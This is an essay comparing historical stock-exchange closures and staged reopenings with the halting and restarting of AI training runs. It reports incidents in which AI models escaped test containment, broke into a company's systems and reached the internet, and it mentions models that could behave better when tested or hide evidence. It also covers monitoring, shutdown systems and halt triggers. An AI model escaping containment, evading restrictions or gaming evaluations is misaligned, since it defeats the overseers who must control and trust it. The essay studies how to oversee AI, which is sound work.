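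Brokers soon began trading in New Street, behind the exchange, and at the height of this market 35 of them worked there, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Wall Street Closed Its Doors for Four Months* (2023). A few leading shares, such as US Steel, fell ten points or more below their last official price. This alarmed the exchange because banks had lent large sums against shares. If the banks valued those shares at New Street prices, they might demand their money back and force more sales. The exchange therefore asked banks to keep using the closing prices of 30 July, barred its members from the street market, and persuaded newspapers not to print regular tables of street prices. Noble still concluded that the street market had done more good than harm, because it let people who had to sell do so.

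A committee of five ran the closure and relaxed it in steps:

| Date | What people could trade | Lowest permitted price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | Listed securities, through the exchange's clearing house | Close of 30 July |
| September | Bonds and unlisted stocks, under supervision | Set by special committees |
| 16 November | Unlisted stocks, on the outdoor "Curb" market | None |
| 28 November | Listed bonds, on the exchange floor | Set by a committee |
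| 12 December | Listed stocks with few foreign owners, on the floor | On average two or three points below the July close |
| 15 December | All listed stocks | Set by the committee of five |
| 1 April 1915 | Everything | None |

The committee chose these dates without a formula. An adviser told it that the exchange could reopen safely once exports were large enough to offset what Americans owed to Europe, and the committee watched for that. On 1 November it still could not say whether the exchange would open before the new year. Exports then rose quickly. By 14 December, the second day of stock trading on the floor, prices were rising and the clearing house could hardly cope with orders for the remaining stocks, so the committee admitted them all to the floor the next morning.

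### Hong Kong, October 1987

Hong Kong's main share index, the Hang Seng, fell 11.1% on Monday 19 October 1987. New York's market then crashed overnight, Hong Kong time. At 8:30 the next morning, the committee that ran the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong decided to suspend trading for four days, although government officials doubted that it should close for so long. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission has published extracts from the official review, the Davison Report, which lists the committee's reasons. These included panic selling, possible runs on banks, a shortage of cash among members, and a backlog of more than 250,000 unsettled trades.

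The futures exchange closed for the same four days and had more urgent problems. Futures traders must deposit money, called margin, when prices move against them. Many customers who had bet on rising prices defaulted, and HK$108 million of the HK$382 million demanded after Monday's fall was still unpaid at the end of Tuesday. The company that guaranteed futures contracts had only about HK$22.5 million in capital and reserves.

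If the guarantee failed, the damage could spread to the stock market. Some investors had sold futures against shares they owned, so that a gain on one would cover a loss on the other. Without the guarantee they might not receive their gains on the futures, and brokers warned that they would then sell shares worth HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion. Over the weekend the government, brokers and the guarantee company's shareholders arranged a HK$2 billion loan. The investors promised not to sell their shares unless they also closed the matching futures.

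Both markets reopened at 11 a.m. on Monday 26 October. Stock trading resumed all at once, and the Hang Seng fell 1,120 points, or 33%, that day. The futures exchange temporarily allowed selling only to close existing positions, but the current month's contract still fell 44%. That evening the authorities arranged another HK$2 billion, which they never needed.

Part of the 33% fall would probably have come on the Tuesday even without the closure, since Hong Kong had not yet reacted to New York's crash when it closed, and other Asian markets also had record falls that week. But the four-day closure did not obviously make the fall smaller, and a government memorandum in the file *Hong Kong stock market and exchange rate* (1989) acknowledges that the closure and the futures crisis harmed the territory's reputation.

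The Davison Report also found that an inside group had run the stock exchange like a private club, and it recommended adding independent members to the governing body. One weakness of letting a committee of brokers decide whether to close the market is that a member who owes money when prices are falling has an interest in closing it.

### London nickel, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) runs the main market in nickel futures. Producers often sell futures to protect themselves against a fall in the price, but a rise can leave them short of cash. Suppose a producer has sold 1,000 tonnes at $25,000 a tonne and the price rises to $50,000. It must post an extra $25 million as margin, usually long before it has been paid for its metal. If it cannot raise the money, it has to buy back its futures, which pushes the price up further.

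After Russia invaded Ukraine, the nickel market went through what traders call a short squeeze. Over three trading days, the price rose from $27,080 to $101,365. Brokers and other members of the London Metal Exchange paid nearly $16 billion in margin. The consultants Oliver Wyman reconstructed the events in an independent review published with the exchange's *LME Group Response to Oliver Wyman Independent Review* (2023).

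The LME had its own automatic price bands. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025), in which the British regulator fined the exchange £9.2 million, explains why they did not help. The staff who operated the bands thought they were meant to catch typing errors and faulty algorithms. When the bands blocked deliberate trades, the staff widened them, and at 4:49 a.m. on 8 March they switched them off. The price was then $60,000, and by 6:08 it had passed $100,000. At most two junior employees normally covered those hours, from Hong Kong, and nobody had told them to wake a manager if the price kept rising. The managers who later dealt with the crisis did not know that morning that the bands were off.

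The exchange's chief executive suspended nickel trading at 8:15 a.m. If the trades already made that morning stood, the clearing house, which guarantees payment on every trade, would have to use those prices to set its next demand for collateral from members. The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) puts that demand at $19.75 billion. The exchange argued that at least seven members might have defaulted, according to Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023). At 12:05 p.m. the exchange announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. The High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) puts the total value of those trades at about $12 billion.

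The investment firm Elliott said this cost it $456 million in profit and sued, arguing among other things that the exchange had no power to cancel the trades and had acted irrationally. It lost in 2023 and again on appeal in October 2024. Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports that the appeal judges considered the cancellations vital to the stability of the wider market. The courts ruled on whether the exchange acted lawfully, not on whether it could have avoided the choice by acting a day earlier. The regulator's findings suggest that the exchange's managers had reason to act earlier. On 7 March they discussed a price cap and a suspension, and decided to wait.

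Nickel trading resumed at 8 a.m. on 16 March, under a new limit on how far the price could move in a day. The first limit, 5%, was so narrow that the price fell straight to it, and the exchange widened the limit on each of the next three trading days. The price reached the lower limit every time. Starting from the official close of $48,078 on 7 March, four such falls work out roughly as follows:

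| Trading day | Daily limit | Lowest permitted price |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 5% | $45,700 |
| 17 March | 8% | $42,000 |
| 18 March | 12% | $37,000 |
| 21 March | 15% | $31,400 |

The price was then back near $30,000, where it had started on 7 March. Trading during Asian hours, when the worst of the spike had happened, did not resume for a year.

### Moscow, February and March 2022

Moscow's main share index fell by a third on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and recovered part of the loss on the 25th. Western governments then imposed sanctions on Russia's central bank. On Monday 28 February the central bank kept the stock market closed, then extended the closure a few days at a time.

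Government bonds resumed trading first, on 21 March. Three days later the central bank allowed trading in 33 large companies for a little over four hours. It banned short selling, and foreign investors could not sell their shares. The government had also said it would use its reserve fund to buy Russian shares. The index ended the first day 4.4% up. The remaining shares resumed trading on 28 March.

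A rise under those conditions is weak evidence of what investors thought Russian companies were worth, because many of the people most likely to sell were not allowed to.

### What restarting in stages achieved

| | New York 1914 | Hong Kong 1987 | London nickel 2022 | Moscow 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, and closures elsewhere | Crash abroad, unsettled trades | Price spike, unpayable margin | War and sanctions |
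| Who decided | Committee of members | Committee of members | Chief executive | Central bank |
| Time closed | Four and a half months | Four trading days | Eight days | Just under four weeks |
| Basis for reopening | Recovery in exports | Date announced at the start | Causes addressed, limits in place | Central bank's judgement |
| Restart | Stage by stage, with minimum prices | All stocks at once | Widening daily limits | 33 stocks, short hours |
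| First prices | Rising | Down 33% | At the lower limit for four days | Up 4.4% |

Hong Kong, the only one of these markets to reopen its stocks without stages, had by far the worst first day. This is weak evidence that stages help, because Hong Kong reopened during a worldwide crash, while New York waited until its main problem had gone away. Minimum prices and bans on selling also distort the comparison, since they can hide a fall by preventing the trades that would reveal it.

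New York's experience supports the more modest claim that reopening in stages let the committee learn something before it took the next risk. The committee began with securities that few foreigners owned. When prices for unlisted stocks held up without supervision, it had a reason to try bonds on the floor, and then the safer stocks. A bad result at any stage would have been easier to contain than a failed reopening of the whole market.

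The minimum prices that stayed in force until April 1915 also made the market harder to close a second time. The war could still produce alarming news, and Noble explains that the committee wanted an automatic check on a panic so that nobody would have to consider closing the exchange again. The once-a-day limit in the present US rule is similar, although New York's minimum prices lasted for months and worked by blocking low prices.

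The nickel limits spread a fall of about a third over four days. That gave members more time to find money, but sellers had trouble finding buyers, because buyers could expect a lower price the next morning. The collars in automatic reopening auctions also widen in steps, but they do so every few minutes, on a schedule traders know.

### The cost of not knowing when

During the open-ended closure of 1914, most brokerage firms cut wages or dismissed staff. Noble says they dared not promise more because they could not forecast how long the closure would last. By May 1915 a relief committee for Wall Street employees had received more than 1,700 applications.

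Uncertainty also made bankers and brokers worry through August that the exchange might reopen suddenly and too early, and the committee had to promise repeatedly that it would give "ample notice". In September the committee avoided calling a special meeting of the full Governing Committee because it might start rumours. If the exchange had published a timetable, a meeting would not have raised that concern.

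Hong Kong's closure caused problems even though investors knew when the market was due to reopen. All but two of the companies running investment funds stopped repaying their customers that week because they could not sell shares to raise the cash. The date also put pressure on the people arranging the futures rescue, who finished the day before the reopening. If they had failed, the exchanges would have had to break their promise to reopen or open without a working guarantee.

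In the nickel market, the harm from the closure is hard to separate from the harm from the cancelled trades. The Bank of England says the disruption undermined confidence in the market, but traders who lost a day's profits had a stronger reason to leave than those who only had to wait a week. The independent review recommended that the exchange set out clearly how it would respond to future crises.

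### Problems that fifteen minutes cannot solve

A short halt helps when people have enough money and willingness to trade but need time to find a price. In these four cases, something other than time was missing, and supplying it took longer than a short halt allows.

The extra time varied widely. In August 1914, brokers warned the New York committee that $40 million to $50 million of securities would arrive from Europe by ship within days and that buyers would have to pay for them. The committee asked each firm for exact figures, and by the next afternoon the total had fallen to less than $9 million, about half of it uncertain. Settling the trades of 30 July took roughly seven weeks, and exports took more than three months to recover. Hong Kong needed five days to arrange its loan.

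A halt can postpone new trades, but it cannot by itself undo what people already owe. If nickel trading had stopped for 15 minutes on the morning of 8 March 2022, the same $20 billion would still have been due afterwards, and the same members would still have been unable to pay it. The suspension gave the exchange time to decide what to do, but the debt was removed only by cancelling trades.

An automatic halt might still have been useful earlier. If trading had stopped before dawn, someone would have had to call a manager while the price was at $60,000 rather than $100,000. In January 2021, a compliance review had recommended that the exchange halt trading or restrict prices for a short time when they moved sharply, and the exchange replied that its bands already did this. The exchange's current daily limit of 15% would have held the price to about $34,000 on 7 March, when it passed $50,000.

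That would have slowed the margin calls, but producers who needed to buy back their futures would have been unable to, and much of the risk lay in private contracts that the exchange could not see. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) reports that the exchange stresses the regulator did not find that the exchange's controls could have prevented the disorder.

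Long closures may therefore be unavoidable in rare cases, but they are tempting in many others. Noble, who defended the closure of 1914, feared that people in financial trouble would demand another in the next ordinary crisis. He thought closing during the panic of 1907 would have been a mistake, because there were still buyers and prices needed to fall.

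## How AI training is halted and restarted today

Software already stops and restarts AI training runs automatically when equipment fails. Halts for safety reasons are much rarer and depend more on people. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and both times it decided during the pause what had to change before work could resume.

### What stopping a run involves

A model in training is a very large set of numbers, called weights, spread across the memory of thousands of processors. In each training step, the processors work through a batch of examples and adjust the weights slightly to improve the results. If the processors stop, anything stored only in their memory is lost. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue the run, such as its position in the training data.

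To restart, the operators remove any faulty machines, load the latest checkpoint onto the processors, check that the machines can communicate, and continue from there. The run loses the work done since the checkpoint. Frequent saving reduces that loss, but each save also takes time. Suppose a save holds up the run for *w* minutes, the software saves every *T* minutes, and a fault occurs every *F* minutes on average. A typical fault comes halfway between two saves, so the share of time lost is roughly:

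- *w*/*T* + *T*/(2*F*)

A training run loses the least time when the interval between saves is *T* = √(2*wF*), where *w* is the time each save takes and *F* is the average time between faults. If a save takes 24 seconds and a fault occurs every three hours, the best interval is 12 minutes, and the run loses about 6.7% of its time. If each restart takes another six minutes, the loss rises to 10%.

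If operators save a checkpoint just before a planned halt, they lose almost no work. An emergency halt may have to happen without one, but even then it usually loses only minutes or hours of training. In a long halt, idle hardware costs far more. If 100,000 processors cost $2 an hour each and sit idle, a halt costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million in two weeks. Developers can reduce this cost by using the processors for other work, but they can't recover the time lost to competitors.

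### Automatic stops for technical faults

The best-known figures on interruptions date from 2024, when Meta reported that a training run for its Llama 3 models on 16,384 processors had stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the stops. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times, and automated software handled the rest.

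Some newer systems act before a machine fails. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, describes software that monitors readings such as the rate of memory errors. When a reading crosses a threshold, the software takes the server out of use, moves its work elsewhere and starts an automatic recovery. NVIDIA, the chip maker, sells software that detects and resolves disruptions in a similar way. Both companies are describing their own products, so their accounts are good evidence that such automation exists, but not of how well it works.

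Training can also go wrong when the machines are working properly. While Google was training its PaLM model in 2022, the model's error rate jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. The error rate did not jump again at the same point.

In all these cases, it is easy to tell whether the restart worked, because the server runs or the error stays low. Safety problems are harder to check. If a model has learned to get around a restriction, that behavior is stored in its weights and may already be present in an earlier checkpoint, and no single measurement can show that it is gone.

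### The pause announced in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be offline during a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately halted its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the halted jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

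OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. It prioritized safety research when moving jobs to more secure systems.

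The company worked out its new security requirements during the weeks after the incident, so it could not have published them as a restart condition when the halt began. They included:

- stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model;
- network controls that still keep a model offline if it breaks through one of them;
- continuous testing with simulated attacks;
- monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at or above a set level of capability use tools.

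OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company also reported that the security work caused great cost and delay, but did not give a sum.

The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, and OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety rules. The company had suspected this since 7 August. It had therefore resumed training because it trusted its safeguards more, even though the model looked more dangerous than a month earlier.

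### The pause of September 2026

According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. It was broader than the first. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. ChatGPT and other public services kept running.

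OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September without an end date. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), and said that it expected to pause again as AI develops. According to TechSpot, OpenAI specifically had to confirm that its fixes worked and complete further tests in which it attacked its own defences before resuming.

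The pause lasted until 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During that time, OpenAI investigated the cause and blocked the route to the internet in two independent layers. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and staff use of its most advanced models. By then it had barred internet access during these models' training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

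OpenAI abandoned the run that had caused the problem and planned a new one. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that the training had already penalised this kind of escape, so the company planned further measures for the new run. If a penalty during training had not prevented the behaviour, resuming from the last checkpoint would have been hard to justify.

During the incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Under the procedure OpenAI had published in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that procedure applied here, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier.

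### The 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping research jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The delay occurs because the software that runs the models stores its permission to continue for a short time before checking again. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

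The stop acts on the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. The models also stop if Control Room fails. This prevents a model from continuing to run when nobody can stop it, but it also means that a fault in Control Room can interrupt harmless work.

Stopping a model's output also stops reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts. In the earlier stage of training, a model learns to predict existing text and doesn't need to produce any of its own, so a halt at that stage would have to stop the training computation directly.

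The 35 seconds begin only when a person or system orders a stop. In September, most of the delay came earlier, between the alert and the manual stop, so a faster switch would have saved little time. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring now automatically stops a job and calls in security staff when it detects that a model has reached the internet. Of the company's safety measures, this is the closest to a circuit breaker. The stop has no preset length like the 15 minutes of a market-wide halt, and staff have to judge when the job can safely run again.

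### Reviews between research, staff use and release

A developer can also hold a model at one stage until someone approves its move to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Before each move, the model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Staff use is riskier because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model respects restrictions and whether people can follow what it is doing. It runs more tests before release and brings in outside testers for the most capable models. An internal safety advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's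 board oversees them.

Such a review doesn't depend on an alarm going off at the right moment. But it takes place between stages, and both of the 2026 incidents happened during research, before any model had reached the next review. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed to close part of this gap by requiring structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, each would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases a goal to build towards and said it was still working on the framework.

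### What developers have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025 and has been under revision since August 2026, sets levels of dangerous capability. At the Critical level, the company needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI says the framework also requires it to slow or stop work on systems it can't safeguard well enough. A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

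People have to judge whether a model has reached the level. Astra scored 100% on one test of its ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the tasks might have been in its training data, so it built a new test from more recent flaws and had experts assess the model. An automatic trigger tied to the first test might have fired because of memorized answers. The company's leadership makes the final decision after advice from the safety group.

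Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew that promise in February 2026. The company argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections. In August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

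Anthropic's argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which is probably too short to decide which company leads the industry. A developer that expects to pause often, or for months at a time, has more reason to worry about falling behind. Anthropic gave up its obligation to stop work in February, but it can still choose to do so. 北京商报 reported, without giving a source, that Anthropic had paused non-essential training after its own models escaped from test environments.

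### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's act on advanced AI. Which models these laws cover depends on the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A developer whose training run crosses one of these thresholds takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but doesn't have to stop the run.

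A US law forcing developers to halt looks unlikely for now. Condon reports that President Trump, asked about AI in September, said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China.

### Proposals for pauses with defined triggers

The best-known early proposal for halting AI training had a minimum length but no trigger. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, asked all developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did.

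Later that year, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing". Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause the related work and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would study the problem, add precautions, and resume only when they had met agreed safety thresholds. This addresses the worry about pausing alone, but competitors who agree to stop work together may break competition law. TechSpot reported in September 2026 that calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development had already helped to prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

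Other proposals limit computation, which is easier to measure than danger. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand processors that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach that limit in about 29 days. Software could count the operations and stop the run at the limit. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models, much as the fixed point triggers of 1988 gradually stopped matching the percentages they originally represented.

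In late 2026 OpenAI proposed thresholds based on what models can do. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, all developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and better predictions give a lower perplexity.

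Software can calculate perplexity during training, so perplexity could be used to trigger a halt automatically. Developers would first have to agree on the test text and on how to compare models that divide text differently. Perplexity could also miss much of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can make the model far better at a task such as hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. That is a good reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI suggests. The proposal is vaguer about how a halt would end. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model but has not said what would count as passing.

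Among all these practices and proposals, only the systems for technical faults both stop and restart a run without a human decision.

| Practice or proposal | Automatic trigger | Fixed duration | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from technical faults | Yes | No | Software reloads a checkpoint |
| OpenAI's stop on internet contact | Yes | No | Staff decision |
| OpenAI's pause announced in August 2026 | No | No | New security requirements in place |
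| OpenAI's pause of September 2026 | No | No | Fixes confirmed and further tests complete |
| OpenAI's Critical level | No | No | Leadership accepts the safeguards |
| Open letter, 2023 | No | At least six months | Not defined |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | Failed test | No | Agreed safety thresholds met |
| Treaty limit on computation, 2025 | Possible | No | A change to the limit |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds, 2026 | Possible in part | No | Proof of safeguards, not yet defined |

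## What the market rules suggest for automatic AI training halts

The market rules for stopping trading apply to AI training better than the rules for restarting it. A training halt, like a market-wide halt, can have a public trigger, a minimum length and two well-separated levels. But an exchange can reopen on a timer because waiting helps buyers and sellers find a price, while a model stays the same however long it sits idle.

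Several writers have compared AI safeguards with trading halts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents, such as many AI agents setting each other off faster than people can react, from cases in which a system works against its operators. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers modelled on US market halts and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. These breakers would act automatically, reset quickly, and leave the AI system disconnected if they failed. Against a hostile system, people would order each measure and keep it in force until they had verified that the danger was gone.

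*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) applies circuit breakers to a controlled market in which AI agents trade with each other. A sudden jump in transactions might raise the agents' costs or slow some of them down, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests automatic limits on military AI, based on the single-stock breakers introduced after the flash crash. *Useful Is Not Governable*, in the personal newsletter meelod, objects to copying circuit breakers literally and argues that the lesson from finance is to set up controls before a failure. The term can also mislead, because the Center for AI Safety and others use "circuit breakers" for an unrelated method of making models refuse harmful requests.

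These proposals mostly concern AI systems in use and apply the general idea of a circuit breaker more than its detailed rules. The conclusions below about training halts are inferences from how each market rule works and has performed.

| Design choice in markets | Does it suit training halts? |
|---|---|
| Public trigger that everyone measures the same way | Yes, but no index of AI danger exists |
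| Minimum halt time | Yes, as time to investigate |
| Restart when the time is up | Only after minor alarms |
| Levels far enough apart | Yes, if the gap is larger than the noise in the score |
| A level that fires once, then waits to re-arm | Yes, if the run stays restricted meanwhile |
| Reference price that resets after each pause | No |
| Staged restart | Yes |
| Simultaneous halt everywhere | Only for dangers that competitors share |
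| Drills and reviews of near misses | Yes, with little change |

### Why waiting helps a market more than a model

Exchanges reopen by default because people can't sell or see current prices while the market is closed. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in October 1987 and also some of the largest cumulative losses. Those countries differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the breakers caused the losses, but it is a reason not to assume that stricter halts protect investors. Waiting makes a market easier to reopen because orders accumulate for the auction.

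A stopped training run harms fewer people than a stopped market. The developer pays for idle hardware and the public waits longer for a better model, but everyone can keep using existing models. However, a pause doesn't change the weights, so a model that has learned to get around a restriction can do it again. Gruetzemacher argues more generally that lifting containment without removing the threat restores the conditions that made containment necessary. London's nickel market had a similar problem in 2022, when a short halt could not have supplied the missing money.

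Time can still help if people use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about later dangers. He thinks researchers could now learn so much from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, the safety gain comes from the research done during the delay, so a rule that fixes only the length of a halt leaves out what makes it useful. The time needed also varies greatly with the problem. Engineers might repair a network setting in three days, but not a model's tendency to deceive.

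Waiting is more useful after a false alarm, because staff can find out that nothing is wrong. A timer therefore suits a trigger that often fires by mistake.

Engineers can still test a model while its training is halted, whereas a closed market produces no new prices. They can load a checkpoint, change the safeguards around it and measure again. A training rule can therefore require a better score before a full restart, which would be the second threshold that the market-wide rule lacks.

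### When the minimum halt ends

Once the timer runs out, a rule can release the run, keep it stopped, or make somebody decide.

Automatic release has the most predictable cost. If idle hardware costs $4.8 million a day, as in the earlier example of 100,000 processors, a three-day halt costs about $14 million, which a developer can budget for. Developers might accept a sensitive trigger on those terms, much as exchanges lowered the first market-wide trigger to 7% when they cut the halt to 15 minutes. A fixed date also leaves little room for dispute about when the halt ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways of ending a treaty that limits training computation. It rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability but low for accuracy, since the risk may be just as great when the time is up. A developer could wait out a training halt without fixing the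 problem that triggered it.

Keeping the run stopped until it is safe avoids that problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety rules, checks whether developers promise to hold development until controls are good enough. It credits Meta with a clear commitment and a four-step process for pausing, but recommends more detail on how development would stop. Other proposals would build the default into the hardware. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes processors designed to stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorization. A developer could not keep a run going on these processors by ignoring an alarm, but the protection would depend on who renewed the authorization and on what evidence.

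The case against open-ended halts is that developers will evade them or never adopt them. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn calls a pause without exit criteria "merely a deferral" and quotes Anthropic's warning that the "incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead. A defector stands to gain more from a halt that might last longer.

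Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and lists speed limits among the principles for a law. Amodei's company would bear part of the cost of a halt, so this is better evidence of what developers would accept than of what would be safe. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey statement did not specify how long the pause would last or who would end it, and support is likely to break down over those details.

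A forced decision is a compromise between the two defaults. Perez proposes that emergency orders against AI systems expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also have to state the conditions for restarting and name who may certify that the operator has met them. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found that none specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the government order a shutdown but sets no time limit and no conditions for resuming.

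A deadline needs a default outcome in case nobody decides in time. Under Perez's proposal, the order lapses and the system may run again. Finke suggests a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would work out safety conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke warns that an expiry date also gives interested parties an occasion to lobby. The choice of decision-makers therefore matters as much as the deadline. Hong Kong's brokers, for example, had their own money at stake when they closed the exchange in 1987.

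The best fallback after a missed deadline probably depends on the alarm level. If a low-level alarm often fires by mistake, the run could restart under restrictions. After a high-level alarm, the run could stay stopped while reviewers publish their reasons for each extension. Stock exchanges similarly use both 15-minute halts and closures for the rest of the day, but the serious training halt would not end automatically the next morning.

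### The missing index

A market-wide halt depends on one number that an outside company publishes every second. Traders can't dispute whether the index has fallen 7%, even if they think that is the wrong trigger. AI has no index of danger, and developers often judge for themselves whether they have crossed a limit. Perez cites the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models, under which each developer decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

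*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the amount of computation as the trigger for a halt. Software can count operations before a dangerous ability appears, whereas a test can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and the paper suggests that an expert panel use broad tests of ability to adjust the limit as training methods improve. If the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a new method reaches the same results with half as many, the panel could lower the limit to 5 × 10²⁴.

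Specific events can be clearer triggers than either measure. A model has either reached the internet or not, so software can stop the job without estimating how dangerous the model is. But such a trigger acts only after containment has failed, just as the single-stock breaker of 2010 acted only after somebody had traded at a bad price. A test score might give an earlier warning, if it is reliable.

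Random error is the simplest problem with scores. Suppose evaluators run 400 simulated tests and count how often the model gets past a restriction. If the true rate is *p* and the number of tests is *n*, the standard error of the result, which is the typical size of its random error, is:

- √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a true rate of 10% and 400 independent tests, the standard error of the measured rate is 1.5 percentage points, so two sets of tests on the same model could easily give 9% and 11%.

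A developer could exploit this error after a halt. If a restart requires a score of 8% or lower, an unchanged model with a true rate of 10% passes about once in ten attempts. A developer that can try ten times and submit the best result has about a two in three chance of passing. With 1,600 tests per attempt, the chance of passing each one falls below 1%. A rule should therefore fix the number of tests and attempts in advance, and count every result.

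Running more tests doesn't make up for tests that are too easy. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a combined 3,000 hours, and none of them got it to produce harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A developer might also train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, so evaluators need new questions and control over who sees them.

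A capable model could also distort the result by behaving better when it recognises a test, whereas a stock index doesn't change its behaviour to avoid a halt. Perez quotes a warning in Anthropic's safety policy that future systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to hide evidence. Among 1,213 publicly reported incidents, Perez found only two cases of AI resisting being stopped. But only about a tenth of those incidents involved agents, so the record is a poor guide to what more capable agents might do.

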